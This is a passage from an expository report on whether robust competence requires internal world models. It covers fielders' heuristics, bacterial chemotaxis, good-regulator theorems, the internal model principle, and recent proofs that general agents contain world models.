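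The researchers say that only an internal model can explain how a fielder runs with their back to the ball. This is true of their simulated fielder, which was designed with a world model. A human fielder needs something stored in memory, but it might be only a guess at the landing place, learned from thousands of earlier balls. Such a guess does not predict the results of each possible action. A system can also combine prediction with a lookup table. The robot arm in *Optimal Control Approach for Non-prehensile Ball Juggling Using a 7-DoF Manipulator* (2026) throws and catches a ball without gripping it. As the ball leaves the tool, the system predicts the peak of its flight and looks up the nearest match in a database of precomputed movements.

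### How a bacterium climbs towards food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second. Between runs it tumbles, which turns it in a roughly random direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends before random motion turns it round, so it compares the current concentration with the recent one. If the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate has been rising, the cell tends to swim for longer before the next tumble. Biologists call this way of following a chemical *chemotaxis*.

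Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA, whose activity makes the cell more likely to tumble. When the concentration of the attractant jumps, CheA activity falls within a fraction of a second and the cell keeps swimming. The activity then climbs slowly back to where it was, even if the concentration stays high. Because of this *adaptation*, CheA activity reflects recent change in the concentration rather than its level. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues held cells in place, changed the concentration in steps of 10%, and found an adaptation time of about ten seconds. Over a wide range of concentrations the cell responds to relative change, so a rise from 100 units to 110 has the same effect as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100.

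Mattingly and colleagues then calculated how much information CheA activity carries about this relative change. A cell would need one bit per run, or about one bit per second, to tell whether the concentration was rising or falling before each tumble. The cells acquired far less. In a gradient where the concentration rises about 2.7-fold over five millimetres, the measured relationship gives roughly 0.009 bits per second, so a cell would need almost two minutes to collect one bit.

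The cell still advances about three millimetres an hour in such a gradient. The researchers also derived the maximum speed any such swimmer could reach with a given amount of information, and a typical *E. coli* reached about 66% of that speed.

So little information is enough because the cell never has to work out which way to go. The biophysicist Robert Endres explains this with a simple model in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026). After a tumble, every direction is equally likely, and only the length of the run depends on the gradient. Suppose that a run at an angle θ to the gradient lasts, on average,

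τ(1 + b cos θ),

where τ is the usual length of a run and b is a small number that grows with the steepness of the gradient. The progress made up the gradient is proportional to this duration times cos θ. Averaged over all directions in a plane, cos θ is zero and cos² θ is ½, so the cell drifts up the gradient at b/2 times its swimming speed. Noise in the cell's chemistry makes some runs too long and others too short, but it does so equally in all directions, and the errors cancel over many runs.

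Larger cells, such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, are thought to estimate the direction of a gradient by comparing concentrations across their bodies. Errors in the estimate send the cell the wrong way, and its performance worsens as the signal weakens relative to the noise. In faint gradients, a cell that extracts less information about its surroundings may therefore be more robust. Endres assumes shallow gradients and simple random noise, and notes that steeper gradients or correlated noise could change the result.

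*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) found that in shallow gradients the bacteria encode about a hundred times less information than physics allows, mostly because of noise in their own chemistry. The physical limit exists because molecules reach the receptors at random moments, so even a perfect detector would be uncertain about the concentration. Biologists had long believed that *E. coli* senses its surroundings about as well as this limit allows. Better sensing might use too much energy, or conflict with the need to work across many concentrations and detect many different chemicals.

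Endres discussed the journal version of this work in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) and suggested that cells "may not need more" information. More information would still help, since simulated cells that used all of it climbed a few times faster. Steeper gradients provide more information, but *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) puts the amount available to the cell at only about 0.4 bits in a gradient ten times as steep as the one above. A cell needs one bit to tell whether it is moving up or down the gradient.

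The quantity relevant to the bacterium's task is the recent relative change in concentration. Unlike the thermostat, the bacterium needs a short memory to measure it. But this mechanism does not represent where the food is or predict what the cell would meet if it turned left.

### The case against inner models

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out actions on it. According to Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world*, a creature without such a model could only react, flinching from pain and reaching for food but doing little else. The fielder and the bacterium suggest that a creature can do more than this just by reacting.

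In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks described mobile robots built from layers of simple controllers. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer consulted a central map. Brooks drew the more general lesson that a robot can use the world as its own model, looking again whenever it needs to know something, provided that it senses the right things often enough. The fielder also benefits from looking again, because a gust of wind that would spoil a forecast immediately changes the angle at which the fielder sees the ball.

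Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton argue, according to Datawhale's course notes *Enactive cognition*, that the world is too complex for any finite model to capture fully. This is true, but a model can be useful without being complete. The caretaker's model of the office block leaves out the colour of the carpets and still predicts the effect of opening a window.

Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" applies to evolution as well as to the creatures it produces. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that there can be a good reason for what an organism does even if neither the organism nor anything else has represented that reason. *E. coli*, for example, delays its next tumble when conditions are improving because cells that did so found more food and left more descendants, and no cell had to know why. Dennett thought comprehension is real, comes in degrees,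 and is built from many competences that don't involve comprehension. His position therefore allows that a creature with enough of the right competences would understand something.

In 2026, the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz applied the argument against inner models to people in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*. He says the brain's job is to produce useful behaviour. If the senses supply enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information to drive behaviour directly, so he asks why it would build a stand-in for the world first. On his account, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move to get through it. He compares the brain to a large language model, which writes one word at a time and feeds each word back in to produce the next.

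His question has a good answer in some cases. A fielder who keeps the ball in view doesn't need a stand-in for it, but one who has turned away gets no useful information from the ball until the run is nearly over. Barenholtz could reply that the brain feeds past experience back in, so behaviour need not depend on present sensations alone. But if the brain can use that experience to predict the results of different actions, it has a world model in the sense used in this report, even if the model looks nothing like a map.

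The comparison with language models does not settle the matter either, because researchers disagree about whether those systems have world models. Barenholtz mentions experiments that recovered the latitude and longitude of cities, and the state of an Othello board, from the internal activity of language models. He rejects the usual conclusion that these systems model the world, but he needs a separate argument to do so. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026), which builds on Barenholtz's theory of language, concedes that the theory says too little about individual judgement. It notes that people can be right about the world as well as produce words that fit the context.

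### One goal in fixed conditions

These examples are compatible with the view that robust competence requires understanding, because the fielder's rule and the bacterium's chemistry each serve one narrow purpose, under conditions they evolved or were designed to handle. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret such a system as having a model, but the model may be trivial.

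The bacterium keeps following its rule when those conditions fail. In the 2021 experiments, *E. coli* swam up a gradient of α-methyl-aspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate that it cannot use as food. The rule works in nature because more aspartate usually means more food, but no step in it depends on whether food is present.

The fielder's rule has a similar limit. It brings the fielder to the ball, but it does not help decide whether a teammate is better placed to catch it, or whether to let a foul ball drop so that a runner cannot advance. A fielder who can predict the flight of the ball and the movements of the other players can use the same knowledge for all these decisions.

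A defender of simple rules can propose adding more of them. Gigerenzer thinks people have an "adaptive toolbox" of rules for different tasks, and Brooks's robots gained abilities as he added layers. This works well for a modest number of goals, but the system needs a way to choose the right rule, and the number of rules could grow quickly. With ten goals and ten kinds of conditions, a separate rule for each combination would mean a hundred rules. If an instruction could list any three goals in order, with repeats allowed, there would be 1,000 sequences to cover under each kind of condition.

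These totals are too high if the rules can share parts, or if one rule covers many cases, as the tangent rule covers balls of every speed. The three-goal sequences might need only the original rules and a way of running them in order. Running the rules in order fails when the best way to pursue the first goal depends on the second, as when a fielder has to catch the ball and then throw out a runner at home plate. The tangent rule gets the fielder to the ball at the moment it lands, but good outfielders try to arrive early and a few steps behind the landing point, so that they are already moving forward when they throw.

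## Theorems about controllers with one task

The fielder and the bacterium look like counterexamples to a well-known theorem. In 1970 two researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, claimed to prove that a good controller must be a model of the thing it controls. If their proof established this, the fielder's rule would have to be either a poor way of catching balls or a model that doesn't look like one. Scientists still cite the theorem, and Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) gives examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics, including a paper of advice for new graduate students that uses it to argue that learning the best policy means learning a model.

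### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wrote that the brain must model its environment and that this was no longer open to question. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

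Conant and Ashby define a good regulator as one that makes the *entropy* of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy is the average number of bits that the best code needs to record an outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the outcome never varies, the entropy is zero. Good regulation in this sense is already a kind of compression, since it shortens the record of what happened. But it does not matter which outcome the regulator brings about, so a controller that kept every office at exactly 50°C would get a perfect score. One of Thobani's reviewers suggested that Conant and Ashby may have thought of holding the outcome steady as the hard part and the target as a matter of choice.

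Take a wine cellar with one air vent. The weather is frosty, mild or hot with equal probability, and the temperature in the cellar depends on the weather and the vent:

| Weather | Vent shut | Vent open |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 12°C | 4°C |
| Mild | 12°C | 12°C |
| Hot | 12°C | 22°C |

Suppose a controller shuts the vent in mild and hot weather but tosses a coin in frost. The cellar is then at 12°C with probability 5/6 and at 4°C with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the controller always shut the vent in frost, the entropy would fall to zero.

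Conant and Ashby show that if a regulator responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring the one that is already more likely. So a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy never does this. It might still toss a coin between responses that lead to the same outcome, as in mild weather, when both give 12°C, but Conant and Ashby regard such a regulator as "unnecessarily complex". The regulators that remain always respond to a given state in the same way.

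Conant and Ashby proved that among the regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcome, the simplest are deterministic functions of the system's state. They call such a regulator a model because a mapping from the system's states determines its responses. The "every" in their title is too strong even by their own criterion, since a regulator that chooses at random between responses with the same outcome performs just as well. Thobani adds that a regulator with some noise might be simpler to build than one without.

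The definition of "model" is a bigger problem, because it includes regulators that respond the same way to everything. A cellar vent nailed shut is a regulator with zero entropy and no randomness. Its response is a function of the weather, because a function may give the same output for frosty, mild and hot weather. By the 1970 definition, the vent is therefore a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at it. Thobani's own example is a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in whatever the angle of the putter.

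Conant and Ashby had a reason to expect more than this from good regulators. A thermostat can act only once the room is too cold, so the temperature always varies a little. A regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can act before the error occurs. In their example, a cow stands in a stream of ice-cold air, and its blood temperature rises without falling first because its nervous system responds to the cold on its skin. But the cow needs only a reflex that links its skin to its muscles and liver, and does not have to predict what would happen if it walked behind a wall.

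### When the controller cannot see the state

Wentworth (2021) pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original proof assumes the regulator observes the complete state of the system. A regulator that just copied this state would count as a model, even though it had nothing to work out.

Most controllers have only evidence about the state. The cellar's controller, for example, might have a barometer but no view of the weather. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the possible states after seeing the observations, such as a 30% chance of frost given today's pressure. If two barometer readings lead to the same posterior, an ideal controller has no reason to respond to them differently. Wentworth showed that if a regulator is the simplest one that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcome),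 its response is a function of the posterior alone.

He was unsure whether the same holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. Entropy depends on all the outcomes pooled, so the best response to one barometer reading can depend on the responses to the others. Harwood (2025) proved that it does in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. His proof fixes the responses to all observations but one, then varies the probability of choosing one response over another after that observation. The outcomes then follow a mixture of two distributions. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so the regulator can always do at least as well by giving the same response to that observation every time.

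Harwood stresses that these results are about behaviour, not structure. A controller that calculates the chance of frost and one that looks up each barometer reading in a table can behave identically, and both satisfy the theorem. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer EQUATION to a complete version of LOOK-UP. A reader objected in the comments that a room thermostat regulates temperature well without modelling anything, and that the theorem leaves out time and feedback. Harwood replied that the set-up is a toy model and that he could not think of a practical example that would meet all the objections.

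### The internal model principle

Control engineers developed a more rigorous result, the *internal model principle*, in the 1970s. Suppose a controller must hold a room at exactly 20°C while the outdoor temperature follows a regular daily wave. The controller receives only an error signal, the difference between the room's temperature and the target. Once it succeeds, the error stays at zero. But the room still needs more heat at night than at noon, so the controller must generate a daily wave internally.

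This result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's because it concerns what is inside the controller. It depends on the controller receiving only the error. A controller with an accurate outdoor thermometer could follow the thermometer instead, much as the cow responds to its skin. The internal model can be very simple. If the disturbance is a steady leak of heat, the controller has to generate a constant, which it can do with a stored number that changes only when there is an error. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, note that biologists have applied the principle to adaptation in bacteria.

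The control theorist W. M. Wonham gave a more abstract version that is not limited to waves and constants. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer for readers without a background in control theory, sets out its conditions. The controller keeps itself and its surroundings within a set of good states. While they are there, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, because there is no error for it to respond to. An observer who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out which good state the whole system started in.

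Each good state of the whole system therefore has its own controller state. If two different good states shared one, the controller would go through the same sequence of states from both, and an observer could not tell the two good states apart, which contradicts the last condition. So someone who knows the controller's state can infer the state of its surroundings, and in this sense the controller contains a model.

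The proof is short because the conditions already contain most of the result. One reader complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The explainer's author said this was about right, but added that Wonham claims real controllers meet these conditions when they work properly.

Many controllers must keep reacting even while they are on target. Baltieri and colleagues point out that this happens when there is noise and the target allows some margin. For example, a heating system that must keep an office within half a degree of 20°C has to keep reacting as people open and close doors. The usual version of the internal model principle also requires that each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. Without this assumption, they can still show that the controller models the whole system, including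 itself, but not that it models the environment alone.

Thobani objects that a system may meet all the conditions without containing anything worth calling a model. He imagines a bicycle with a suspension spring travelling over ground that gradually levels out. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states match the ground's states one to one. When the ground is level, the spring stops changing. The spring thus meets Wonham's conditions, but it reflects only the ground under the wheel at that moment, and nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to predict the next bump.

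One could respond by requiring that the surroundings no longer affect the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani's second example, a rock on a beach, meets this requirement too. The waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock also contains a clock, such as a steady pattern of radioactive emissions. The height of every later wave can be worked out from the rock's location and its clock. The wave is high if the rock is on the beach at an even-numbered time or on the seabed at an odd-numbered time, and otherwise it is low. Grouped in this way, the states of the rock match the states of the waves, though the rock makes no use of the match.

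Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that a controller or some other agent can use to guide its actions. This seems right and fits the earlier point that a model with no effect on behaviour should not count as understanding. The daily wave inside the heating controller meets this condition because it drives the furnace, but it is not a world model, because it represents only the rhythm of the disturbance and not the effects of actions.

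A defender of the principle can also object that Thobani's spring does not regulate anything. Thobani counts regulation as perfect whenever the ground is level, but the ground would level out even without the spring. To tell whether a controller has achieved anything, we need to know what would happen without it.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, builds this comparison into the definition of a good regulator. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a record x. He compares the record of outcomes when the regulator is working with the record when its output is set to zero:

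Δ = K(record without the regulator) − K(record with the regulator).

The regulator is good if Δ is positive, so good regulation is by definition compression of the outcome. Ruffini counts the regulator as containing a model of the world if knowing the regulator reduces the number of bits needed to describe the world. He writes this reduction as M(W:R).

He then assumes that shorter programs are more probable to begin with, each extra bit halving the probability. Given the record with the regulator on, he proves that the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is at most

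C × 2^M(W:R) × 2^−Δ,

where C is a constant. Ruffini takes this to mean that if a regulator greatly simplifies the outcome, it is very unlikely to share little information with the world.

The nailed vent casts doubt on that interpretation. Suppose that the weather is random and that the vent is open when there is no regulator. A thousand days of cellar temperatures then take about 1,585 bits to describe, since each day has three equally likely outcomes and needs log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits. With the vent nailed shut, they take only a few bits, because every temperature is 12°C. So Δ is more than 1,500 bits, but knowing that the vent is always shut barely shortens a description of the weather.

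Ruffini's formula gives this combination a minute probability because any particular run of random weather is improbable, whatever the regulator. If we hold the weather fixed and compare regulators that produce the same record, the one that adds fewer bits to the description of the whole is more probable. The nailed vent adds very few, and a controller that stored the entire weather record would be no more probable. The bound therefore does not seem to favour regulators that model the world over regulators that shut it out.

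### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth found a more convincing way to connect good control with having a model. His idea was to make the controller store information before it knows what the information is for. The steps are as follows:

1. The controller receives some observations that bear on the unknown state of the system.
2. It keeps a summary of the observations and loses the rest.
3. It then receives a second message, which sets the task.
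4. It chooses a response using only the summary and the task.

The summary must be as small as possible while still allowing the best response to every possible task. Wentworth also requires the possible tasks to be varied enough that, for any two observations that lead to different posteriors, the best responses differ on at least one task.

The smallest adequate summary is therefore the posterior. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the best response to every task is the same for both, so a summary that distinguished them would waste space. If they lead to different posteriors, some task calls for different responses, so a summary that merged them would sometimes lead to the wrong one. The summary must distinguish observations exactly when their posteriors differ, but it can encode the posterior in any form.

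Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming there is only one best strategy, though he argues the result holds without this assumption. Unlike Harwood's theorem, his applies to something inside the controller, namely what it has in memory between the observations and the task.

### A hundred noisy readings

Suppose that a heater controller receives 100 readings of a room's temperature, which does not change while it takes them. The readings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the errors follow a bell curve. Before the readings arrive, no temperature is more likely than any other. The mean of the readings then has a standard error of

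2/√100 = 0.2°C.

If each reading is one of 512 values, enough for every tenth of a degree from 0 to 51.1°C, it takes 9 bits to store, and the full list of 100 readings takes 900 bits.

If the target is fixed in advance at 20°C, the controller needs to keep only one bit, which records whether to heat. It can compare the mean with 20°C, store the result and discard everything else. The stored bit is a task-relevant quantity, but it may not be enough to decide whether to heat if the target later changes to 18°C.

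Now suppose the target will be either 18°C or 21°C, and the controller learns which only after the readings are gone. Two bits are enough to record which of three cases holds: the room needs heat for both targets, only for the higher one, or for neither. Each additional target adds another case, and if the target could be any temperature, the controller must store the mean of the readings.

For some tasks, the controller must also store how uncertain its estimate is. Suppose it must turn on the heat if there is more than a 10% chance that the room is below 18°C, because someone frail is sleeping there. With a mean of 18.3°C from 100 readings and a standard error of 0.2°C, the chance is about 7%, so the heater stays off. If the sensor had failed part of the time and supplied only 25 readings, the standard error would be 0.4°C. The same mean would then leave a 23% chance that the room was too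 cold, and the heater should come on. If there were always 100 readings, a designer could build the standard error into the controller, but if the number of readings varies, the controller must store that number.

The exact mean takes 16 bits and the number of readings takes another 7. These 23 bits determine the posterior, so the controller can discard the order and scatter of the readings. If the size of the sensor's errors were unknown, the scatter would be evidence about it, and the controller would also need to keep some record of the scatter.

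In this example, the model is the posterior, and it compresses the noisy inputs exactly when different inputs can lead to the same posterior, as do the many lists of 100 readings that share a mean of 18.3°C. The posterior is the smallest adequate compression only when the tasks that may follow are varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter.

The second condition is the important one for the claim that understanding is compression. Compressing 900 bits to 23 leaves the controller with an estimate of the temperature and of how reliable that estimate is, but compressing further to one bit destroys the estimate. A controller with a single fixed task and a strong penalty on memory use would therefore end up with no model of the room. The variety of possible tasks prevents compression below 23 bits.

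Unlike a two-part code, this kind of compression loses data for good, since nobody could recover the 100 readings from the posterior.

The argument fails if the controller has no incentive to save memory. A controller with plenty of storage could keep all 900 bits and work out an answer when the task arrived, or look one up in an enormous table. Pressure to compress is therefore one of the reasons Wentworth's theorem requires a model, along with the late arrival of the task. The theorem also applies only to controllers that perform perfectly. A controller allowed slight mistakes might round the mean to the nearest tenth of a degree and save 7 bits.

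A posterior about the temperature of a room is also less than a world model, since it does not predict what the furnace will do. The theorem can cover such predictions if they depend on something unknown. Suppose the controller's observations carry information about how fast the building loses heat, and one possible task is to have the top floor warm by eight in the morning as cheaply as possible. The summary would then have to include what the controller has learned from them about the heat loss, which is part of what the caretaker knows. Other theorems cover agents that must meet many goals, and deal with the effects of actions directly.

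### Beliefs that an observer can read into a regulator

Virgo and colleagues accepted that many successful systems have no obvious model inside them, and asked whether an observer could still describe those systems as having beliefs. Their definition of success doesn't require entropy or probabilities. An observer picks a set of good joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if this good set contains a non-empty set of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. We can call this a safe set.

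Take a thermostat that turns the furnace on when it reads a temperature below 19°C and off when it reads one above 21°C. Between readings, the room warms by at most half a degree if the furnace is on and cools by at most half a degree if it is off. The goal is to keep the room between 18°C and 22°C. A safe set consists of these combinations:

- furnace on, room between 18.5°C and 21°C;
- furnace off, room between 19°C and 21.5°C.

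The observer can now use the safe set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the furnace is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 18.5°C and 21°C, because the safe set pairs those temperatures with that state. If the next reading is 21.3°C, the furnace goes off and the belief changes to between 19°C and 21.5°C. An ideal reasoner would remember the exact reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a belief to become vaguer, as long as it never excludes a possibility consistent with both the earlier belief and the new reading.

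The paper proves that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to every good regulator. These beliefs always change consistently with what the agent senses, and they always imply that the goal is being met. Conversely, any agent for which such beliefs exist is a good regulator. The theorem does not require the special conditions of the internal model principle, and it covers agents that see only part of their environment.

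This generality makes some of the beliefs trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its single "belief", that the door is somewhere in the safe set, never changes. The thermostat's beliefs do change, but it has only two, both about a single number. At the other extreme, a detective narrows the set of possible culprits with each clue. Virgo and colleagues think the important factor is how closely the agent's internal state is intertwined with its environment, but they have not yet found a way to measure this.

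The beliefs also depend on the observer, who decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the goal is, and which safe set to use. The observer can also choose an environment other than the real one. If a thermostat would work equally well in an office and a greenhouse, an observer can interpret it as having a model of either.

For people who think competence requires a model, the theorem offers a way to describe every successful regulator in terms of beliefs, and the description is not purely invented. Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make it possible are real features of the system. This supports something like McCarthy's view that it can be correct to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat.

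Sceptics about inner models can accept all this with little change to their view. The theorem does not require the thermostat to contain anything beyond a switch and a sensor, and the observer needs to know how the room behaves to work out what the thermostat "believes". Conant and Ashby advised designers to start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice, because a designer can make a good doorstop without thinking about what it "believes".

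## Theorems about agents with many goals

A doorstop needs only a single unchanging "belief" because it has only one thing to do. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) considered agents that must be ready for many different goals. They proved that anyone who sees enough of such an agent's choices can work out how its surroundings respond to each action. A later version of the paper, *General agents contain world models*, defines a world model as a function P(s′ | s, a).

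### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always recover from a mistake.

A simple goal is for a certain state or action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal may allow alternative sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. It can succeed in two ways, each a sequence of three sub-goals. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which here is three.

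The agent's policy takes the goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve. The failure rate δ is therefore relative to the best policy. If the best policy would succeed only half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must succeed at least 48% of the time.

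### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose that a radiator valve in the office block sticks, and opens on only 70% of the occasions when the controller tries to open it. An observer who does not know this figure can discover it by giving the controller an either-or goal:

- switch on a green lamp, then have the valve open on at most k of the next ten attempts; or
- switch on a red lamp, then have the valve open on more than k of them.

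The lamps only commit the controller to one alternative before the attempts begin. After that, all it can do is close the valve and try again, so its chance of success depends on k and on the lamp it chose:

| k | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

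A controller that always makes the better choice will change from red to green at k = 7. The observer sees only the lamps, but can conclude that the valve opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, because the change would come at a different k for any other value. The observer recovers the whole function P(s′ | s, a) by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

A less reliable controller may choose the wrong lamp when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.5, it could change colour anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8. With δ = 0.04, it must change at k = 7, because choosing the wrong lamp at k = 6 or k = 7 would give it less than two-thirds of the best available chance.

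Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for getting into the right state and acting, and one for the outcome. The lamp takes one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For an agent that meets the conditions up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Take P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04:

- at n = 6, the bound is √(0.5 / (5 × 0.96)), or about 0.32;
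- at n = 51, it is √(0.5 / (50 × 0.96)), or about 0.10.

At a depth of 6, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82, which is barely informative. At a depth of 51, it must lie between 0.40 and 0.60. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the agent must handle goals with about 5,200 sub-goals. The error shrinks faster with depth if the agent is nearly perfect.

Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model does not help here. The agent can look at its surroundings at every step, but it has to choose a lamp before there is anything relevant to see.

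### One step or one goal

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal about the next state without its choices placing any limit on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target, not how likely it is to do so. In a building where all actions have the same effect, every choice is equally good, so whatever the agent chooses, an observer cannot rule out that it is in such a building. And in that building, the probability that a cold room will be warm at the next step could be anything from 0 to 1.

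The choices do carry some information, since they show that no other action would have been better. They just never show by how much.

An agent with only one goal does not have to have a world model, even if it looks further ahead. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) analyses a policy that is optimal for a single fixed reward. An observer who initially knows nothing about the environment gains N log₂ m bits of information about it by learning the policy, where N is the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, whereas a world model has to specify 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. As in Wentworth's theorem, a model is required only when the agent has a variety of tasks.

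### An experiment that broke the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and then recovered a model from the agents' choices alone. As the depth of the goals rose from 10 to 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps. For the agents with 10,000 steps, nearly all of the improvement came by a depth of 50.

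The agents failed completely at some goals, however much experience they had. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, because the better-trained agents did well on average. As one would expect from the theorem, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goal the agents could handle at a given average failure rate.

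The experiment is weaker evidence that competence requires a model, because the researchers built one into every agent. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The results show that the recovery method still works when agents' competence is uneven, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one. Deeper goals barely helped with the agents that had only 500 steps of experience, presumably because the method was already recovering those agents' estimates, including the errors.

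Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version of the theorem for agents that need only do well on average over the either-or goals. Deeper goals shrink only part of the error bound. The rest is always at least as large as the average failure rate, so if that rate is 0.04, the bound cannot fall below 0.04 however deep the goals are.

### Random choices and hidden states

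The original theorem applies only to agents that never choose at random and always see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

For agents that choose at random, δ must be below ½. An agent that tosses a coin to pick its lamp succeeds half the time whatever the value of k, so it always gets at least half of the best possible chance, and we learn nothing from its choices. An agent with a lower failure rate must favour the better lamp whenever the two chances are far enough apart. The guarantee is weaker than before, at about 0.18 instead of 0.10 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 25 attempts.

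Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can ask the agent to choose between one success and several failures in a row. If an agent that always chooses correctly prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row, then the probability of success, P, is at most (1 − P)³ and at least (1 − P)⁴, which puts it between 0.276 and 0.318.

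The result about hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same, so an agent there could never learn from experience how the world works. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all its attempts. The agent only has to think when it chooses a lamp at the start, which requires the right value of P and some arithmetic. It may achieve its goal without ever knowing it. If the goals were about what the agent observes instead of the true state, the agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about P.

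Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have *learned* a world model, but this example suggests that "learned" is too strong. The proof shows that the agent's choices carry the information, and it would also hold if a designer had supplied it.

Nayebi's treatment of hidden states is closer to ordinary cases. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose a room is at 19°C and the bet is on whether it will be warmer in ten minutes if nobody touches the heating. If the temperature has been rising, the probability that it will be warmer is 0.8, and if it has been falling, 0.2. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both. In one case it will win 20% of the time when it could have won 80%, a failure rate of 0.75. Its average failure rate over the two cases is 0.375, the same as tossing a coin would give. An agent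 with a low failure rate must therefore remember which way the temperature was moving.

Bets at even odds show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same bet. To recover the actual probability, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between the bet and a series of lotteries with known chances. Nayebi concludes more generally that "necessity is task-relative", meaning that an agent doesn't have to keep track of a difference that none of its tasks depends on.

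### New environments

In all these results the goals vary while the environment stays the same. Robust competence also includes coping with changes to the environment. Richens and Everitt had already proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others, and how.

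The agent in this theorem makes one decision, based on what it can observe, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, or hiding one of the agent's observations. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise. If it makes the best decision after every such change, and after every random mixture of these changes, an observer can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence the score.

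Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To see how the doctor's decisions could reveal a causal model, suppose the doctor cannot test patients and must decide whether to isolate them. Isolating an infected patient scores 2 points, isolating an uninfected one loses 1, and leaving a patient on the ward scores 0. Isolation is worthwhile if more than a third of the patients are infected.

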